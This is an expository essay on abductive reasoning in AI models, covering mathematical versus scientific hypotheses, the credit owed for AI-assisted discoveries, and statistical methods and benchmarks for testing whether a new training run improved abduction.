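Proving a theorem often takes an idea that isn't in its statement. For example, to show that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, a geometer can draw a line through the top corner parallel to the base. The angles between this line and the two sides equal the two angles at the base. Together with the angle at the top, they form a straight line, so the triangle's three angles add up to 180 degrees. The proof is easy once someone has thought of drawing the parallel line.

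This resembles abduction because the line is new and no rule requires drawing it. The logical definition also partly fits. A mathematician with a background theory *T* and a target *O* looks for an intermediate claim *H* such that *T* and *H* together entail *O*. A promising *H* is worth trying to prove, much as a promising scientific hypothesis is worth testing.

But once the mathematician proves *H* from *T*, we know that *T* entailed *O* all along, and no later observation can overturn the result. A scientific hypothesis adds something that the background theory doesn't contain, so later observations can still overturn it. The stuck heater was a good explanation until the handheld thermometer read normal. The mathematician also doesn't need to find the best proof, since two proofs of one theorem can both be correct, whereas a technician has to choose between incompatible explanations.

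Peirce distinguished routine deduction, in which the conclusion follows from what the premises already mention, from "theorematic" deduction, in which the reasoner has to introduce something extra, such as the parallel line. He valued the second kind highly, but he too classified it as deduction rather than abduction.

The 3-SAT result also differs from Peirce's schema because it began with a goal, not with a surprising observation such as computers solving huge 3-SAT problems unexpectedly fast. It is good evidence that a model can generate a new idea nobody supplied, but it didn't involve choosing between rival explanations of a fact. It also doesn't refute Zahavy's argument about general relativity, since Einstein needed new axioms about the physical world, while the proof works within axioms that mathematicians already accept.

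Other work in mathematics is much closer to abduction. In 1978 John McKay noticed that the number 196,884, from the theory of a function called *j*, was one more than 196,883, from the study of a giant symmetry group called the Monster. The two subjects had no known connection. Mathematicians suspected that some structure linked them, gathered more matching numbers, and eventually built such a structure and proved that it explained the matches. If true, their conjecture would explain a surprising coincidence, and it was reasonable long before anyone could prove it. A model that proposed an explanation of this kind would provide better evidence of abduction than one that solved an equally hard problem chosen by someone else.

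### The cost of a wrong guess

A model can succeed in mathematics even if its ideas are nearly always wrong, because checking them takes little effort. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 contains an idea that works. A million independent attempts would have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one success, and a proof checker could identify it. At the same rate, a laboratory that can run only 50 experiments would have about a 0.05% chance of success. To have a 90% chance, it would need about 4.5% of its hypotheses to be right, which is 4,500 times the original rate.

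The same quality of guessing can therefore look brilliant in mathematics and useless in biology. Even in mathematics, checking alone isn't enough, because no computer could check every possible proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts just 20 tokens long. The model still has to keep nearly all the possibilities from coming up, as Peirce thought insight did.

Experiments are noisy as well as slow. Suppose an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of correct hypotheses and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 hypotheses.

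| Share of hypotheses that are right | Right ones with a positive result | Wrong ones with a positive result | Chance that a positive result is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

Repeating the experiment helps filter out wrong hypotheses. If the laboratory retests the positive results in the middle row, about six right hypotheses and two or three wrong ones pass again, so 72% of the hypotheses that pass twice are right. But this takes nearly 60 more experiments. Generating more hypotheses makes the problem worse if it lowers their quality.

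A failed check is also less informative in a laboratory than in formal mathematics. When Lean rejects a proof, the model can try to repair the step that failed. But if an experiment detects no effect, the hypothesis may be false, the cells may have been unhealthy, or the effect may have been too small to measure.

Scientists report a similar imbalance. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

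Checking the AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu told Hall that this burden varies between fields, because formal rules can settle whether a proof is valid, while a prediction about what a protein does has to be tested in a living system. Robots may eventually reduce the burden, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou said that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry experiment for now, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

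Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists for their survey through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and many of the researchers who ran it work for Google, which sells AI. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory lost funding or staff, and the answers don't show whether the untested hypotheses are good. If models had become much better at choosing between hypotheses, scientists could discard more of them before testing, and the backlog might shrink. One would expect the backlog to grow if models had improved faster at generating hypotheses than at choosing between them, but it would also grow if they had improved at both and experiments hadn't sped up.

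### Who deserves the credit

Anthropic's preprint on ART lists six people as authors, although its title credits the discovery to "autonomous AI agents". The company's 3-SAT paper names Anthropic as its contributor and credits the discovery to a Claude model.

The argument for crediting the model is strongest when the model supplies the decisive idea. Nobody told the enzyme agent to look for repeats or suggested the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. If a graduate student had come up with either idea, colleagues would credit the student. It would seem odd to withhold that credit only because a supervisor had picked the topic and someone else had run the experiment.

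People also have a good claim to credit. In the enzyme work, they chose the subject, wrote the instructions, decided which report to pursue and did the experiments. After the first 21.5 hours they also directed the analysis, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The search also depended on other people, who had built the DNA database and identified the enzyme family. Some critics argue that companies should present AI as a scientific tool, like a microscope, because producing new knowledge takes many people and instruments.

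The microscope comparison works well for the protein designs, where Claude followed a plan that people had given it and ran software that other researchers had written. It works less well for the repeats, because a microscope can show someone an unusual cell but doesn't pick it out, count its parts or search the literature for others like it.

Everyday use falls in between. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring new directions often asked the model what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. People may not remember afterward whether they or the model thought of an idea. The messages could help establish this, although OpenAI, which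 employs or pays all three researchers, has an interest in the answer.

Experiments can show what caused a discovery, but they can't settle who deserves credit for it, which is partly a matter of fairness and custom. For the enzyme search, someone could give an older Claude model the same instructions, database and reviewing agents. If the older model also noticed the repeats, the setup would explain the finding better than the newer model's training. If the older model missed them in run after run, much of the newer model's success in noticing them would be due to its training.

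## How to tell whether a new training run has improved abduction

Rerunning the enzyme search with an older Claude model would compare two models on a single problem. A general claim that training has improved abduction needs many problems, and researchers also have to rule out other reasons for a higher score. They could compare an old and a new model in this order:

1. Write down the claim, the smallest gain that matters and the planned analysis before testing either model.
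2. Use problems that neither model can have seen.
3. Give both models the same prompts, tools and inference compute.
4. Score hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection separately.
5. Add deductive and inductive problems built from the same material.
6. Test what the models' explanations predict against evidence that neither model had.

### Fixing the claim and the conditions

A claim that a new model is better at abduction has to be specific enough to test. For example, it might say that the new model names the true fault in unseen simulated buildings at least 5 percentage points more often than the old one, when both can take the same measurements and write up to 64,000 tokens. Writing the claim down before testing stops researchers from running many tests and reporting whichever one improved. If nothing has changed and each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm,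 there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference.

Researchers should also check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that compares two batches of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The design also includes comparisons with a known difference, to check that the test can detect a real change.

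Fresh problems have to be newer than the new model's training data, because a question published between the two training runs might be familiar to the new model but not the old one. Problems set in invented worlds avoid this, as do problems that software generates on demand. *DERELAB* (2026) generates problems that test reasoning about rules with exceptions, and can make them harder as models improve. For real questions, *Before the Action* (2026) reconstructs what investigators knew before they reached a conclusion, with controls on dates and leaked answers.

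A comparison can be unfair even with identical prompts if the prompt suits one model better. DeFAb, the test in which models repair small biological theories, has an extreme example. With one style of prompt, Cooper and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 solved 306 of the 336 problems and the newer Sonnet 5.5 solved only 133. With another style, Sonnet 5 solved 244 and Sonnet 5.5 solved all 336. All of Sonnet 5.5's failures were answers that broke the required format. Evaluators should therefore test both models with several prompts.

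A token limit can also mislead. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. An unfinished answer scores zero, so a model can gain just by learning to finish in time. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the original models often ran out, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. On problems where training had helped under the tighter limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%, but the original models scored 80% when given about 64,000 tokens. A fair comparison therefore needs several limits, including one that lets both models finish.

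Giving two models equal tokens also doesn't give them equal computation, because the larger model uses more for each token. If the claim is about what a model can do with a given amount of computation, the smaller one should get extra samples.

### Splitting success into two stages

A model succeeds at a whole abductive problem if the right explanation is among its candidates and it then picks that one. Across a set of problems,

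success = coverage × correct selection,

where correct selection is the share of covered problems on which the model picks the right candidate. Suppose an old model succeeds 30% of the time and a new one 45%. At least three different changes could produce that gain.

| Model | Coverage | Correct selection | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| New, with better generation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
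| New, with better selection | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| New, somewhat better at both | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

A laboratory would benefit only from the higher coverage if it can test every candidate, and would do equally well with any of the three new models if it can run only one experiment per problem.

To measure generation and selection separately, researchers can ask the old and new models for the same number of candidate explanations, then have each choose one from its own list. Their selection rates aren't quite comparable, because a model that generates better candidates may also generate more plausible wrong ones. So researchers can also have each model choose from the other's lists. If the old model succeeds more often with the new model's lists than with its own, the new model generates better candidates. If the new model picks the right explanation from the old model's lists more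 often than the old model does, it is better at selection.

It can be difficult to judge whether a candidate explanation is right. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) notes that a valid claim may not match any answer on a fixed list, and that a claim may name the right variables but get the direction or size of the effect wrong. Its test therefore uses simulated worlds whose hidden mechanisms the evaluator knows.

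Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, built a test that gives partial credit for this. It has 194 datasets, some from real life and some written to follow hidden rules. In one task, the model reads descriptions of college applicants and works out what gets people admitted. For the datasets with hidden rules, the main score is

discovery rate = share of true features found × average correctness of the stated relationships.

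Suppose four features decide admission. A model that finds three of them and describes their effects with an average correctness of 0.8 has a discovery rate of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The best model's rate was 93.8% on the easiest problems and 38.8% when several features interacted. The difficulty is adjustable, so a better model still has room to improve. Liu and colleagues also checked the judge model against two people on 100 pairs of hypotheses. It agreed with them 89% of the time on whether a hypothesis contained a true feature.

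Their controls for prior knowledge are especially useful. In one, models proposed hypotheses from the task description without seeing any applicants. All four models still scored above 50% on the easiest admissions problems, presumably because it is easy to guess that good grades help. In another, the researchers reversed the rules, so that an F in mathematics got students admitted. Three of the four models could still find simple reversed rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% on complex ones. If a new model improves only on the normal version, it may just know more about college admissions.

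The discovery rate doesn't penalize false hypotheses, so a model could raise it by guessing more. Researchers should limit the number of guesses or report what share of them are true.

### How many problems a comparison needs

A score on a limited number of problems is an estimate. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent problems right, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). AbductionBench uses 50 problems from each dataset, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. If two models each answer a different set of 50 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 10 points, so a true gain of 5 points would usually be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

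Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a large enough test. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain (80% "power") and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If both models score about 50% and their results are independent, each model needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 problems.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 comes from the power, and each 0.25 is the variance of one model's score on a single problem.

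Giving both models the same problems reduces the number of problems needed. Much of the noise in a score comes from whether the test happened to include easy or hard problems, and this noise largely cancels when researchers subtract one model's result from the other's on each problem. Only the problems on which the models differ then carry information about which is better. If the new model alone is right on 15% of problems and the old one alone on 10%, a gain of 5 points, the variance of the difference is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475, compared with about 0.5 for separate sets of problems, and roughly 780 shared problems are enough. If the models agreed more often and the gain stayed the same, fewer problems would be enough.

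A test provides less information when its questions are related. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Similarly, ten questions about one invented world provide less information than one question about each of ten worlds. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzes a public ranking of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models aren't statistically significant.

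Asking each question several times also makes smaller gains detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Whether the gain is specific to abduction

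A new model may score higher on abduction problems because it reads more carefully or follows instructions better. Matched problems that require other kinds of reasoning can help detect this. For example, evaluators could use a simulator of heated storerooms to test how well the model deduces readings from a known fault, predicts the next readings in a series, and explains odd readings.

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare when the starting scores differ. Suppose abduction rises from 40% to 52% and deduction from 80% to 88%. Abduction has gained more percentage points, but deduction started closer to the maximum. A common way to allow for this is to compare gains in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. The gain for abduction is ln(0.52/0.48) − ln(0.40/0.60), or 0.49. The same calculation for deduction gives 0.61, so deduction improved more by this measure.

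| | Old model | New model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction | 40% | 52% | 12 | 0.49 | 20% |
| Deduction | 80% | 88% | 8 | 0.61 | 40% |

Percentage points show how many more faults a technician would find, while log-odds give more weight to gains near 0% or 100%, on the assumption that they are harder to achieve. Neither scale is uniquely correct, so these results support the claim that both abilities improved, but not that abduction improved more.

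Researchers can avoid the dispute by setting the difficulty so that the old model scores about the same on both tasks. If the new model then scores higher on one task, it has improved more on that task by either scale. Researchers should set the difficulty by adjusting the simulator, not by picking problems the old model got wrong. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so even the old model would do better on a second try. When Yang had to pick problems by their results, he used half of each model's answers to choose the problems and the other half for scoring.

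If all three abilities rise equally, abduction has still improved, but the cause is probably general. Some shared improvement is expected, because a model has to deduce what its hypotheses predict before it can test them.

### Testing explanations on new evidence

An explanation should predict something beyond the facts that prompted it, but checking it against a few extra observations may not be enough. When He and colleagues tested programs written to explain a set of examples, even those that passed four hidden tests disagreed with one another, averaging about 1.5 different predictions per input on one set of puzzles. A good test therefore includes cases where explanations that fit the existing observations make different predictions.

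Software can score how well a model finds such cases. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten simulated worlds, including populations of predators and prey, the spread of a disease and hidden sources of a signal. The model chooses up to ten experiments, and the software calculates the expected information gain of each one:

EIG = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it.

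The same calculation works for the hot storeroom. After the three high wall readings, the technician has roughly 0.57 bits of uncertainty about the cause. A handheld thermometer reading would remove 0.46 bits of that on average, while another wall reading would remove almost none. BoxingGym compares the model's choice of experiment with the best of 100 random ones, so a model that kept taking wall readings would score badly even if it guessed the right cause.

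Afterwards, the model has to explain what it found, within a length limit, to a second model that hasn't seen the experiments and must use the explanation to make predictions. This tests how useful the explanation is to another model, and it is hard to pass by listing the observations. Gandhi and colleagues always used GPT-4o as the second model. Keeping the second model fixed is important for a fair comparison, because if an old and a new model each apply their own hypotheses, a gain may come from better application rather than better hypotheses. In HypoBench, hypotheses written by a Qwen model gave 78.0% accuracy when the same Qwen model applied them but 64.7% when GPT-4o-mini did.

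In BoxingGym, models with 32 billion parameters predicted and explained better than versions with 7 billion. Models often did better when the researchers hid the subject of the experiment, because they then relied on fewer assumptions. The information score measures what an experiment reveals about the unknown numbers in a law whose form the software already has, so it may undervalue an experiment that would distinguish between two kinds of law. Two of the ten worlds use a language model to play the human participants, and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) left them out because they partly test that model's preferences.

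Cooper and colleagues are developing a version of DeFAb that tests whether an explanation covers the right cases. In their example of a flightless penguin, an exception for that bird alone would now fail because it misses a second penguin, and an exception for all birds would fail because it wrongly predicts that other birds can't fly. An answer passes if it changes the right predictions and no others, even if it doesn't match a reference answer. This would close the loophole that let simple programs solve the entire released test.

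### Attributing a gain to training

Even a carefully measured gain may not come from more training, since companies usually change several things at once. Researchers can isolate the cause by comparing models that differ in only one way.

Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during a single training run. The model's design and the source of its data stay the same, so a steady rise from early to late checkpoints is good evidence that training caused it. But two checkpoints aren't enough to show a steady rise. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 32B, an open model, a few sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, and then a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The model did the arithmetic correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores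 on ordinary tests stayed stable.

One test that is close to abduction gives the model 90 or more minor facts about an unnamed historical figure and asks it to identify the person. For one figure, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onward, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who the person's doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. Comparing one early checkpoint with one late one could therefore show a large gain or loss by chance, so researchers should test several neighboring checkpoints at each stage.

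Comparing checkpoints can show which stage of training raised a score. *How2Everything* (2026) scores models on how well they write instructions for practical tasks. OLMo-2 7B scored 10.4 at the end of ordinary pretraining and 22.3 after "midtraining", a further stage on more carefully chosen text. If abduction scores jumped similarly during midtraining, the choice of text would be a more likely cause than the amount.

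To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) lists several with public checkpoints, including OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion. It also lists two 7-billion-parameter models from one project, one trained mostly on ordinary language and the other with more code, so researchers can compare the effects of different data at a fixed size.

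For reinforcement learning, the right comparison is an ablation, which repeats the training without one ingredient. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, but only one gets the reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can make this comparison. The team also trained versions by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, after removing practice problems that overlapped with its earlier data. If those problems had stayed in, the training might only have helped the model recall answers it had already seen.

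*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends reporting both accuracy with one sample and coverage with many, because accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Problems that only the trained model solves also need rechecking. Yang found 144 such physics problems, but only about five (3.5%) were confirmed when he drew new answers or read the solutions.

Another control is to train on bad examples. Cooper and colleagues plan to train one copy of a model on theory repairs that their checker accepts and another on matched repairs that it rejects. If both copies improve equally, they have learned what an answer should look like rather than how to find a good one. The researchers haven't run the experiment yet, but they will call a gain meaningful only if it is at least 5 points and the margin of error excludes zero.

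Ablations are expensive at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would cost $2.75 million at market prices. Pretraining and related stages took about 47 of the run's 56 days. Reinforcement learning was part of the remaining nine, so repeating it alone costs much less than repeating the whole run. Only the companies that own flagship models can repeat either the reinforcement learning or the whole run for those models.

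### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| What the new model does better | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Scores higher on a public multiple-choice test | Contamination, or skill at ruling out bad options |
| Gets higher ratings for its written explanations | Judges' tastes, or a more persuasive style |
| Finds more hidden causes in fresh problems | More tokens, better formatting or wider knowledge |
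| Does so under equal conditions, with gains in generation and selection measured separately | Differences between the models other than the amount of training |
| Improves steadily across one training run, or only when a particular stage is included | Skill limited to the kinds of cause that the test's designers thought of |
| Makes more confirmed predictions about open questions, with every failure counted | Chance, if the predictions are few, or an unusually favorable choice of questions |

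Confirmed predictions come last because nobody knew the answers in advance, so neither the training data nor the test's designers could have supplied them. Researchers also need an ablation to show that training caused the improvement.

Counting every failure is easiest when researchers can look up the result of any experiment. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses real measurements of how small changes to a neural network affect its accuracy. A model proposes ten hypotheses at a time, for example, that one change helps more when another part has a certain setting, and the measurements show which are true. The researchers registered their plan in advance and also asked language models how probable such claims were. Without those estimates, a model could score well by proposing only what everyone already believes.

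### What would count against improvement

It would undermine a claimed gain if the gain vanished when the old model got as many tokens as it needed, appeared with only one style of prompt, or disappeared when the researchers reversed the usual rules or hid the subject. It would also undermine the claim if the new model's explanations fit the given facts better but failed on new ones, as GPT-5.4's long formulas did, or if its accuracy with one sample rose while its coverage fell.

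A result that isn't statistically significant is evidence against improvement only if the test was large enough. Suppose the measured gain is 1 point. With 50 separate problems for each model, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 21. With 780 shared problems and the rate of disagreement used above, the margin is about 3.5 points, so the true gain is very unlikely to be more than 4.5 points. Researchers who had said in advance that they were looking for a gain of at least 5 points should conclude that the training run didn't produce a gain that large.
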